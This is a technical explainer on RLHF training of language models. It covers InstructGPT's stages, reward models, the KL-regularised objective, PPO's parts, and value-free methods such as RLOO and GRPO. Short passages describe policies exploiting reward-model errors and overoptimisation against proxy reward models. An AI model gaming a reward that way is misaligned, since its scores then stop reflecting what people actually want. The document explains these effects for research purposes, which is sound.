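# Fine-tuning language models on their own samples with a learned reward model, compared with PPO

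## How InstructGPT-style training works and what the alternatives keep

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for adjusting a language model so that people prefer its answers. A language model is a neural network that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and produces an answer by sampling one token after another. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, mostly from the internet. The resulting model continues text well but often fails to do what a user asks. For most requests, developers can't write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually compare two answers and pick the better one. RLHF turns these choices into a numerical score and trains the model to give answers that score highly.

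Most later work starts from OpenAI's InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three training stages: imitating example answers, training a scoring model on human comparisons, and using reinforcement learning against the scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had already used much the same procedure in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) to make a 774-million-parameter model continue stories in a given style and summarise articles. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the requests customers typed into OpenAI's test interface, which included brainstorming, rewriting and code.

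In this literature, "the policy" means the language model being trained. The policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible answer y to a prompt x.

### The three stages

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The training set had about 13,000 prompts. Contractors wrote nearly nine in ten of them, but the researchers generated many of these as variants of the same instruction, so there were fewer distinct tasks than prompts.

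In the second stage, the contractors ranked model-written answers instead of writing their own. They ranked between four and nine answers for each of 33,000 prompts, about four fifths of which came from customers. Each ranking gives many comparisons, since four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Ouyang and colleagues used these pairs to train a reward model, a copy of a language model whose last layer they had replaced with one that outputs a single number. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and running it took far more compute.

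The third stage needs no human labels. The policy starts as an SFT model. It samples answers to prompts from a set of 31,000 customer prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an update rule that limits how far each step can move the policy, then makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI ran this for 256,000 sampled answers, or about eight per prompt. For the version it named InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed in pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone had lowered scores on several public benchmarks.

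Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. These well-known results include the gains from imitation as well as those from reinforcement learning. The comparison with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time, better shows what the second and third stages added.

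### From comparisons to a score

The reward model rests on an assumption about how people choose, known as the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that A is preferred to B is σ(1), or 73%. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the prediction at 73%.

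Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which y_w won and y_l lost, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). If the two answers score 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first and 1.31 if the labeller chose the second. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the labeller chose. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs from a prompt and processed those pairs together. When they had shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the model overfitted within a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs.

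Because only differences in score matter, the zero point is arbitrary and can vary from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state as a lemma that adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Comparison data therefore cannot show that an answer scoring 3 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1 on another. Researchers set the zero by convention. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged 0.

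Ouyang and colleagues tested the reward model on unfamiliar people by dividing their labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The model predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training set, so it had learned something more general than the habits of particular contractors. For reference, the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group who supplied none of it agreed on 77.3%.

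A reward model's best possible accuracy may be higher than the 73% rate at which labellers agreed with each other. Two labellers can disagree because either one departs from the majority view, whereas a model that always predicts the majority choice is wrong only when the labeller it is compared with departs from that view. If labellers are interchangeable, 73% agreement is compatible with a best possible accuracy anywhere from 73% (some pairs are obvious and labellers split evenly on the rest) to about 84% (all pairs are equally hard). The reward model may therefore have been close to the limit or well short of it. It ordered about three pairs in ten differently from the labeller, and reinforcement learning then searches for answers with high scores, whether or not the scores are right.

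A single score per answer also hides disagreement among labellers. If half of them prefer a curt reply and half prefer a chatty one, the Bradley-Terry model can only give the two replies equal scores.

### The objective and its optimum

Left to maximise the score alone, a policy would drift towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

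maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over prompts from the training set and answers sampled from the policy. π_ref is the frozen reference model, usually a copy of the SFT model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model would rarely produce. β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

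Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid and to preserve some randomness in the answers. In their story task, labellers judged only style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic. Some researchers limit the divergence instead of penalising it, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) do in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* with what they call a divergence budget. The two approaches are nearly equivalent, since a tighter budget corresponds to a larger β.

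This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π and a given prompt x, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

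In words, the ideal policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Take a prompt with just two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model, with scores of 2 and 1. The odds in favour of the better answer are then exp(1/β):

| β | Odds for the better answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
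| 0.2 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.02 | about 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | practically 100% |

Suppose two answers are equally likely before reinforcement learning. At β = 1, the theoretically optimal policy gives the better answer exactly as often as labellers would choose it. Smaller values turn a mild human preference into a near certainty. OpenAI used β = 0.02, at which the optimal policy would almost never give the worse answer.

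Trained policies stop well before that point. Ziegler and colleagues compared PPO's policies with an estimate of the optimum on a task whose reward function they knew. They found a significant gap after 2 million samples, which more training largely closed. A policy's distance from the reference model therefore depends on the length of the run as well as β, and two methods with the same β may end up at quite different distances.

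The ideal policy also depends on the reference model's probabilities. If the reference model gives the better answer a probability of 1% and the worse one 99%, the ideal policy at β = 0.5 still gives the better answer only 7% of the time. This kind of training changes the probabilities of answers the SFT model might already have given, so it is very hard to reach an answer that the SFT model would practically never give.

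The solution π* is known, but a training algorithm is still needed because computing π* directly requires Z(x), a sum over every possible text. Ziegler and colleagues could approximate π* by drawing many answers from the original model and reweighting them, but only while the divergence stayed small. At larger divergences, this took too many samples. PPO and the alternative update rules are practical ways of moving a network towards π*. The alternatives can also use the fact that the reward has no fixed zero. Rafailov and colleagues prove in a second lemma that adding a per-prompt constant to the reward also leaves π* unchanged, so an algorithm can subtract a typical reward for the prompt to reduce noise without changing its target.

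### On-policy samples, win rates and gold reward models

Training is on-policy when it uses answers sampled from the current version of the model being trained. The third stage of InstructGPT is on-policy because the policy answers a batch of 512 prompts, is updated on those answers, and then answers the next batch. SFT is not on-policy because people wrote the answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), as Rafailov and colleagues first proposed it, is not on-policy either, because it trains on a fixed set of answer pairs. It also uses no reward model.

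InstructGPT's policy learned from fresh samples at every step, but its reward model had learned mainly from the answers of earlier models and then stayed fixed.

Researchers compare the finished models by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to that of a comparison model. (Papers often call the comparison model a "reference model" too, but it is unrelated to π_ref.) *Preference Learning Made Easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only measure with a basis in preference data alone, and that average reward is equivalent to it only where the Bradley-Terry assumption holds.

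A win rate still depends on the opponent, the prompts and the judge, which is now often another language model. AlpacaEval, a benchmark described in *RainbowPO* (2024), uses a strong model such as GPT-4 as the judge. The benchmark's designers checked the model's judgments against 20,000 human annotations. Long answers inflated the results, so a later version estimates what the preference would have been if both answers were the same length. This raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between models, from 0.93 to 0.98.

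Using human judges doesn't guarantee good output either. Labellers preferred one of Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers to human-written summaries on 96% of Reddit posts, although it mostly copied whole sentences from the post. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

Human verdicts are also expensive, and some experiments need hundreds of thousands of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and optimised policies against the proxies. Because the gold model can score any answer at almost no cost, they could track its score throughout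 training as a stand-in for true quality and see where it diverged from the proxy's score.

Researchers still use this design at larger scale. Aouad and colleagues use a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and train proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Such experiments measure very precisely how a weak reward model differs from a stronger one. They don't measure how either model differs from human judgment, and they will not reveal any blind spot that the two models share.

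### What later methods keep and where they depart

DPO, the best-known alternative to PPO, in its original form drops the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to a fixed set of human comparisons. It keeps the frozen reference model and usually the SFT start. Methods that train the policy on its own samples, scored by a learned reward model, generally keep more of InstructGPT's setup. They start from an SFT model, train the reward model on pairwise comparisons, keep the policy close to a frozen reference model, and use prompts that need no labels.

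*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) is typical. It uses 10,000 examples for SFT, 10,000 instructions for preference data and 20,000 unlabelled instructions for reinforcement learning, all with a 7-billion-parameter model, and its reference model is the SFT model. The part of OpenAI's method most often left out is the pretraining text mixed into the third stage.

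Alternatives to PPO that keep the learned reward model also keep its weaknesses. A better update rule cannot correct what the reward model has learned wrongly from its labellers, and may lead the language model to exploit those errors sooner.

The steps around InstructGPT's core method have changed more than the method itself. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares InstructGPT with newer recipes in which preference training is one of several steps. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe, uses about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, then finishes with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. These rewards come from a rule or checker, such as a check that the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known answer, instead of a learned model. DeepSeek R1 relies mainly on verifiable rewards and adds preference-trained reward models for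 general requests in its last stage.

A developer who keeps a learned reward model can change the preference-based part of InstructGPT's training in two ways. The first is to replace PPO with a simpler rule for learning from scored samples. The second is to keep PPO but retrain the reward model on the policy's own outputs, so that its scores stay accurate as those outputs change.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the second and third stages "can be iterated continuously". Labellers compare answers from the current best policy, and their comparisons are used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, most of the comparisons came from SFT models and only some from policies trained with PPO. Ziegler and colleagues had tried continuous relabelling three years earlier and found it so awkward to run that they recommended collecting labels in batches.

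The two departures are independent. Reward learning on policy (RLP), a method from Lang and colleagues, makes only the second. They train a reward model and a policy in the usual way, retrain the reward model using that policy's answers but no new human labels, then run PPO again from the SFT model with the new scores. Their baseline also uses PPO, so any advantage RLP shows over it is evidence about the reward model, not the update rule.

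## How PPO updates a language model, and which of its parts matter

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, before researchers applied it to language models. Standard methods at the time took one gradient step on each batch of experience and then discarded it, because taking more steps often changed the policy so much that it got worse. PPO limits the change, so it can take several steps on each batch. It also usually relies on a value model, a second network that predicts the reward still to come from a partial answer. The limit and the value model both add settings to tune, and the value model also requires a good deal of extra computation and memory. Researchers have since asked whether language models need either part, because they start out far more competent than an untrained robot.

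### One PPO step

The policy samples an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the training program records the probability of each sampled token. PPO treats each token as a separate decision based on the prompt and the tokens before it.

The reward model then scores each finished answer. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets out the usual way to turn this one score into a reward for every token. The last token receives the whole score, and every token pays a KL charge of

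β · [log π(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t)]

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the tokens before it. With β = 0.05, a token that has a probability of 30% under the policy and 10% under the reference model costs 0.05 × log 3, or about 0.055. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model earns a small bonus. Over a whole answer the charges add up to β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and the average of that sum over the policy's answers is the KL penalty in the objective.

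Next, the value model takes the same text and predicts, at each token, the total reward from there to the end, after subtracting the KL penalty. Lambert describes it as an additional copy of the language model. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted total and the actual one. Developers usually initialize it from the reward model, which already outputs a single number and has been trained to score answers. Ouyang and colleagues judged their 175-billion-parameter reward model a poor starting point because it was less stable, and in preliminary experiments the 6-billion-parameter size led to equally strong policies.

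The program then combines the rewards and the predictions into an advantage for each token, an estimate of how much better that token did than expected. Several gradient steps make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The value model is trained on the same batch. The updated policy then answers a new batch of prompts.

### Generalised advantage estimation

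PPO as used on language models usually computes advantages with a formula from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the surprise at each token:

δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is the token's reward, s_t is the text before the token, and V(s_t) is the value model's prediction at that point. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, but InstructGPT and most other language-model work set it to 1. If the prediction rises after a token, the surprise is positive. The advantage adds up this surprise and all the later ones, with shrinking weights:

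Â_t = δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1 and decides how much the later surprises count.

Suppose a three-token answer gets a final reward of 1, with no KL penalties. The value model predicts 0.2 before the first token, 0.5 before the second and 0.6 before the third. The surprises are 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The last column of the table gives the advantage the first token would have had if the same first two tokens had led to a final reward of 0.

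| λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 1 if the final reward were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.4 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With λ = 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction. The first token's advantage changes from 0.8 to −0.2 because of a third token that it did not influence. The estimate is right on average, but this variance makes it unreliable for any single answer, so the policy needs many samples to learn from it. With λ = 0, the first token's advantage stays at 0.3 whatever the third token is.

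That steadiness depends on the value model being accurate. Suppose it wrongly predicts 0.9 instead of 0.5 after the first token. With λ = 0, the first token's advantage rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and the second token's falls from 0.1 to −0.3. These estimates are biased, and training on them would discourage a good second token. With λ = 1, the first token's advantage stays at 0.8. The second token's falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but the drop is the same for every token the policy might have chosen there, so on average the error favours none of them. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than variance, because more samples reduce variance but can't remove bias.

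Answer length also matters, because the final reward enters the first token's advantage with a weight of λ raised to the number of tokens that follow. With λ = 0.95, a common choice, that weight is about 7% in a 53-token summary and practically zero in a 1,000-token math solution. The training signal for the early tokens of a long answer then comes almost entirely from the value model's predictions.

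### The clipped objective

Given the advantages, PPO adjusts the policy to maximise

E[ min( ρ_t · Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_t ) ]

The expectation is an average over the tokens in the batch. ρ_t is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so its limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

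Suppose a token had a probability of 10% when the policy sampled it and has a positive advantage. Gradient steps raise its probability until it reaches 12%. Beyond that, the clipped term is constant, so the token stops contributing to the gradient. A token that also started at 10% but has a negative advantage stops contributing once its probability falls below 8%. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the gradient active when the policy has moved the wrong way. If updates from other tokens have lowered the positive-advantage token to 7%, the unclipped term is smaller, and the gradient still raises the token's probability.

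Even with the clip, a token's probability can still change by more than 12%, because all tokens share the same network and updates for other tokens affect it too. The clip's ratio compares the policy with its own state at the start of each batch, whereas the KL penalty compares it with a reference model that stays frozen for the whole run.

On the first gradient step after sampling, the policy hasn't changed yet, so every ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. OpenAI split each batch of 512 answers into eight parts and took one step on each, so the clip could affect only the last seven steps.

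Limiting the update was essential on simulated robots, and clipping worked better than a KL penalty. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. The average score was −0.39 without any limit on the update, largely because the trained policy did far worse than a random one on one task. The average was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2, and between 0.62 and 0.74 with various KL penalties in place of the clip.

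### Memory and implementation

PPO keeps up to four language models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. The reference and reward models aren't being trained, so they need only two bytes per parameter at the usual precision. Training the policy and value model also requires storing gradients, the optimiser's running averages and often a more precise copy of the weights. In a common setup, each of these two models needs about 16 bytes per parameter in total. Four models of 6.9 billion parameters each then need roughly 250 gigabytes, including about 110 for the value model, before counting the memory used to process text. OpenAI limited memory use by pairing even its 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter value model.

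Much of PPO's reputation for difficulty comes from details its equations leave out. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) listed more than 20 of these details after rebuilting an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They used models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds for each. Even on machines with eight Nvidia H100 processors, they had to move the reference and reward models of the largest runs into ordinary computer memory.

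Some easily missed details can spoil a run. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the same model give the same token a different probability each time. The ratios are then no longer 1 at the start of a batch and the KL penalties become unreliable, so Huang and colleagues turned it off. Answers cut off at the length limit cause another problem. The reward model learns to score a text only at its end marker, which these answers lack, so their scores are meaningless. Giving them a fixed score of −1 solves this and also teaches the policy to finish within the limit.

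Even a routine rescaling of the rewards can change the outcome. Huang and colleagues divided the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation, an optional step in OpenAI's code. The summaries became shorter, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, chose them less often. Among summaries of similar length, the rescaling made little difference. Someone comparing two training methods could easily mistake such an effect for a difference between the methods.

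The random seed also mattered. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted far from the reference model, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these policies ran words together without spaces. Strictly speaking, PPO had worked, since both runs reached higher values of the training objective. But the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger ones, so some of PPO's apparent instability comes from a weak reward model.

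### The first ablations

The case against PPO starts with *Back to Basics*, in which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) removed PPO's parts one at a time. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on conversations with an assistant, using a learned reward model, and first varied λ. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each lower value they tried (0.95, 0.5 and 0), so relying more on the value model's predictions to reduce noise made the results worse.

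They then removed the clip for both the policy and the value model. Learning was no worse, and perhaps slightly better. Before its removal, the clip had affected less than 5% of the loss on average across all their models and datasets.

Ahmadian and colleagues explain this by noting that a language model starts from a much better place than a robot with random weights. In a fine-tuned Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, they found that after the first token of an answer, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability at each step and the top 16 had more than 90%. Since the policy rarely chooses outside a few plausible tokens, its gradients are less noisy and its updates are rarely destructive. There is then no reason to accept bias in exchange for less variance, and the clip has few destructive updates to prevent. They also argue that the whole answer can count as a single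 decision, because the score arrives only at the end. That removes the need for a value model and leads to simpler methods such as RLOO, which compares several answers to the same prompt.

PPO with λ = 1 still uses a value model's predictions as the baseline, so the λ result doesn't show that PPO can do without a value model. Schulman and colleagues point out that values of λ below 1 add bias only when the value model is inaccurate, so the experiment is good evidence that this value model was too inaccurate to rely on. A more accurate one might have given a different result.

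The clipping result also depends on the settings. Ahmadian and colleagues took two gradient steps on each batch. Every ratio is 1 on the first step, so clipping could affect only the second. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch, which lets the policy move further from the one that generated the batch. Ahmadian and colleagues also judged these ablations by the reward model's score and did not study over-optimisation.

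Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic* ("critic" is another name for a value model), compared runs that took several gradient steps per batch with runs that took one. They worked in a different setting, training a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with long written reasoning and verifiable rewards. They looked back over 74 of their own training runs and counted a run as failed if the randomness of the policy's choices collapsed or grew out of control. Of the 29 runs that took several steps per batch, 23 failed, including all eight that used the standard clip of 0.2 on both sides. Of the 45 runs that took a single step per batch, in which the clip was never active, 8 failed.

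The runs also differed in their starting models, length limits and rewards, so the comparison is not controlled. All eight single-step failures used smaller batches and rewards that the researchers later dropped. Still, the runs that took many steps failed even with clipping, and the runs that took one step did not need it. For language models, taking few steps and averaging each over many answers seems to matter more than clipping.

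### The case for the value model

The best argument for keeping a value model is that an accurate one could locate a mistake in a long answer. If a model solves several steps of a mathematics problem correctly, then makes one mistake and reaches the wrong result, RLOO and GRPO give every token in the answer the same negative advantage, including the tokens in the correct steps. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that its value model scored at 0.6 after a correct opening and at 0.1 after a step that wrongly dismissed a valid solution. With λ = 0, that step would receive an advantage of −0.5, and the correct steps before it would receive almost none of the blame.

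With λ = 1, the correct steps would be penalised too, since each step's advantage is the final reward, 0, minus the prediction. Only the average over many answers would show that these steps were harmless. Assigning credit precisely within a single answer therefore requires a low λ, which requires accurate predictions.

Ordinary value models are not very accurate, even when they are large. Shan and colleagues trained value models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict whether an 8-billion-parameter model would solve a problem, ten times at each size. The larger ones were hardly more accurate, and results varied sharply with the random seed. Given two possible next passages of a solution, an ordinary value model picked the better one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Shan and colleagues suspect that this is partly because judging a half-finished solution can take many steps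 of reasoning, and an ordinary value model has to produce its estimate in a single pass through the network.

They therefore trained a value model to reason in writing before giving a rating from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's recent success rate, because the chance of success depends on who is finishing the solution. This model picked the better of two passages 71% of the time. With verifiable rewards, the policies trained with each method had these average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

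| Method | Value model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with written reasoning | Reasons before rating | 51.9% |
| VC-PPO | Ordinary, trained in advance | 50.4% |
| GRPO | None | 50.2% |
| RLOO | None | 49.9% |

The ordinary value model did almost no better than GRPO, which fits what Ahmadian and colleagues found with a learned reward model. The reasoning value model did better, and its lead held in repeated runs, but most of the gain came from two of the six benchmarks. Each training step also took about 2.1 times as much computation as in standard PPO.

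Reusing a value model that has already been trained can save time and memory. Li and colleagues trained one with PPO on about 563,000 answers that a checker had marked right or wrong. They then froze it and used it as both the baseline and the reward, after correcting its bias against long answers and converting its score to pass or fail. After 300 further steps, the policy averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for a policy that kept using the checker and training its value model. Both had started from 40.0%, so the results are close partly because neither method had much effect. Freezing the value model cut the time per step by 28% and saved 9.4 gigabytes of memory on each processor.

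Their measurements also show that early in an answer, a value model is poor at distinguishing right from wrong attempts at the same problem. After 256 tokens, its predictions were already very good at separating answers that would succeed from answers that would fail, but mainly because some problems are easier than others. Given a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, it ranked the right one higher only 53% of the time after 256 tokens, 60% after 1,024, and 84% after 4,096. Early in an answer, the value model was therefore mostly estimating how hard the problem was, which the average reward of several answers to the same prompt also measures.

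*Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from conventional reinforcement learning that such averages generally can't replace a value model for assigning credit over time. It also observes that PPO and even REINFORCE, the basic method behind RLOO, do unexpectedly well on language models. The results in favour of value models come from mathematics with verifiable rewards, where answers run to thousands of tokens. Summaries and chat replies scored by a learned reward model are usually much shorter, so token-by-token credit has less to improve.

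## Updating without a value model: REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

RLOO and GRPO do without PPO's value model by sampling several answers to the same prompt and comparing their scores. Both descend from REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Cai (2025) points out in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that researchers were improving machine translation systems from user feedback in much the same way before large language models appeared.

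### The REINFORCE gradient

Ahmadian and colleagues treat the whole answer y as a single action. For a prompt x, the policy's average reward is then

J = Σ_y π(y|x) · R(x, y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers and R is the reward model's score minus the KL charge for the answer. Holding R fixed for the moment, the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

∇J = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) · R(x, y)

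No program can add up every possible text, and it can't estimate this sum by sampling either, because ∇π is not a probability distribution. But the gradient of log π is ∇π/π, so ∇π can be rewritten as π · ∇log π:

∇J = Σ_y π(y|x) · R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) = E[R(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x)]

This is an average over the policy's own answers, so a few samples give an estimate of it. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the change in the parameters that makes answer y more likely, and the reward scales that change. log π(y|x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

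Subtracting a baseline b from the reward adds a term to the gradient whose average is

E[b · ∇log π(y|x)] = b · Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = b · ∇(Σ_y π(y|x)) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. We can move b outside the sum only if it does not depend on which answer the policy sampled, but it may depend on the prompt or on other answers to the same prompt. The same identity lets us hold R fixed. The KL penalty does change with the parameters, but its gradient is β · ∇log π(y|x), which also averages to zero.

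Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make the gradient estimate much less noisy. Suppose a policy has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B, and gives each a probability of 50%. ∇log π is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A has a reward of 11 and B a reward of 10, sampling A gives a gradient of 5.5 and sampling B gives −5. The average, 0.25, correctly favours A, but each sample is at least 20 times larger and half of them have the wrong sign. With a baseline of 10.5, both samples give 0.25.

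### Five ways to set the baseline

The simplest baseline, which Ahmadian and colleagues use for plain REINFORCE, is the running average of all rewards so far. It works poorly with a learned reward model, because the scores can be shifted by a different amount for each prompt. If the answers to one prompt score between 7 and 9 and the running average is 2, the update pushes up the probability of all of them, including the worst. These errors cancel over many samples, but they add noise to the updates.

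RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages. This baseline is a noisy estimate, so if rewards for a prompt have variance σ², the advantages have variance σ² · (1 + 1/(G − 1)), where G is the number of answers. That is 2σ² with two answers and 1.33σ² with four. Beyond four, extra answers reduce the noise from the baseline only slowly.

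ReMax uses the score of the greedy answer as its baseline. The policy produces this answer by taking the most likely token at every step. This requires generating one more answer and scoring it with the reward model. If the greedy answer scores well above or below the average, the baseline removes less noise, but the gradient stays unbiased.

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which replaced PPO's value model with the average reward of a group of answers to the same question. It subtracts this average from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation and keeps PPO's clip. *REINFORCE++* (2025) instead normalises across the whole training batch, on the grounds that the mean and standard deviation of about a thousand answers are nearly constant, so the bias they cause vanishes as the batch grows.

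The table compares the advantages for four answers with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. In this example, the running average is 2, the greedy answer scores 4, and the batch has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Method | Subtracts | Divides by | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Running average | – | −1, 0, 1, 4 |
| RLOO | Mean of the other three answers | – | −2.67, −1.33, 0, 4 |
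| ReMax | Score of the greedy answer | – | −3, −2, −1, 2 |
| GRPO | Group mean | Group standard deviation | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | −0.5, 0, 0.5, 2 |

*Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) classifies the baselines in RLOO and ReMax as independent of the sampled answer, and GRPO's as dependent on it, because the group mean includes that answer's own reward. This dependence does little harm by itself. In the example, subtracting the full group mean gives −2, −1, 0 and 3, which are three quarters of the RLOO advantages, and a constant factor only changes the step size. The paper also shows that the least noisy baseline is a weighted average rather than a plain one. It weights each answer's reward, after the KL penalty, by the squared size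 of that answer's gradient ∇log π, because answers with large gradients contribute most of the noise.

### Dividing by the spread of the scores

GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a larger effect, because the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose the four answers to a second prompt score 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05. The RLOO advantages are −0.027, −0.013, 0 and 0.04, a hundredth of those for the first prompt. The GRPO advantages are the same as before: −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60.

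Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 5 points means that labellers would prefer the higher-scoring answer 99% of the time, and a gap of 0.05 means 51%. So by the reward model's own scores, labellers would have almost no preference among the four answers to the second prompt. The order of those answers may well come from small errors in the reward model, yet GRPO reinforces the top answer as strongly as on the first prompt. Programmers usually add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but the 0.0001 in Lambert's example code barely changes a standard deviation of 0.019.

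This problem is much milder with verifiable rewards. If a checker marks eight answers as 0 or 1 and four are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, so GRPO multiplies the centred rewards by 2. If only one is right or only one is wrong, the standard deviation is 0.33 and GRPO multiplies them by about 3. The spread of a learned reward model's scores has no such lower limit.

The division is useful because it limits the effect of a single absurd score. In a group of G answers, no GRPO advantage can exceed √(G − 1), or 1.73 for a group of four. If the reward model wrongly scored the best answer in the first example at 60 instead of 6, that answer's advantage would be 58 under RLOO, enough to dominate a batch, but only 1.73 under GRPO.

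One compromise is to subtract each group's mean and then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as a variant of REINFORCE++ does. In a batch with only the two example prompts, the best answer to the first would have an advantage of about 2.3 and the best answer to the second about 0.02. The advantages in the near-tie stay small, and the size of the update no longer depends on the reward model's scale. However, a single extreme score can still shrink the other advantages in the batch.

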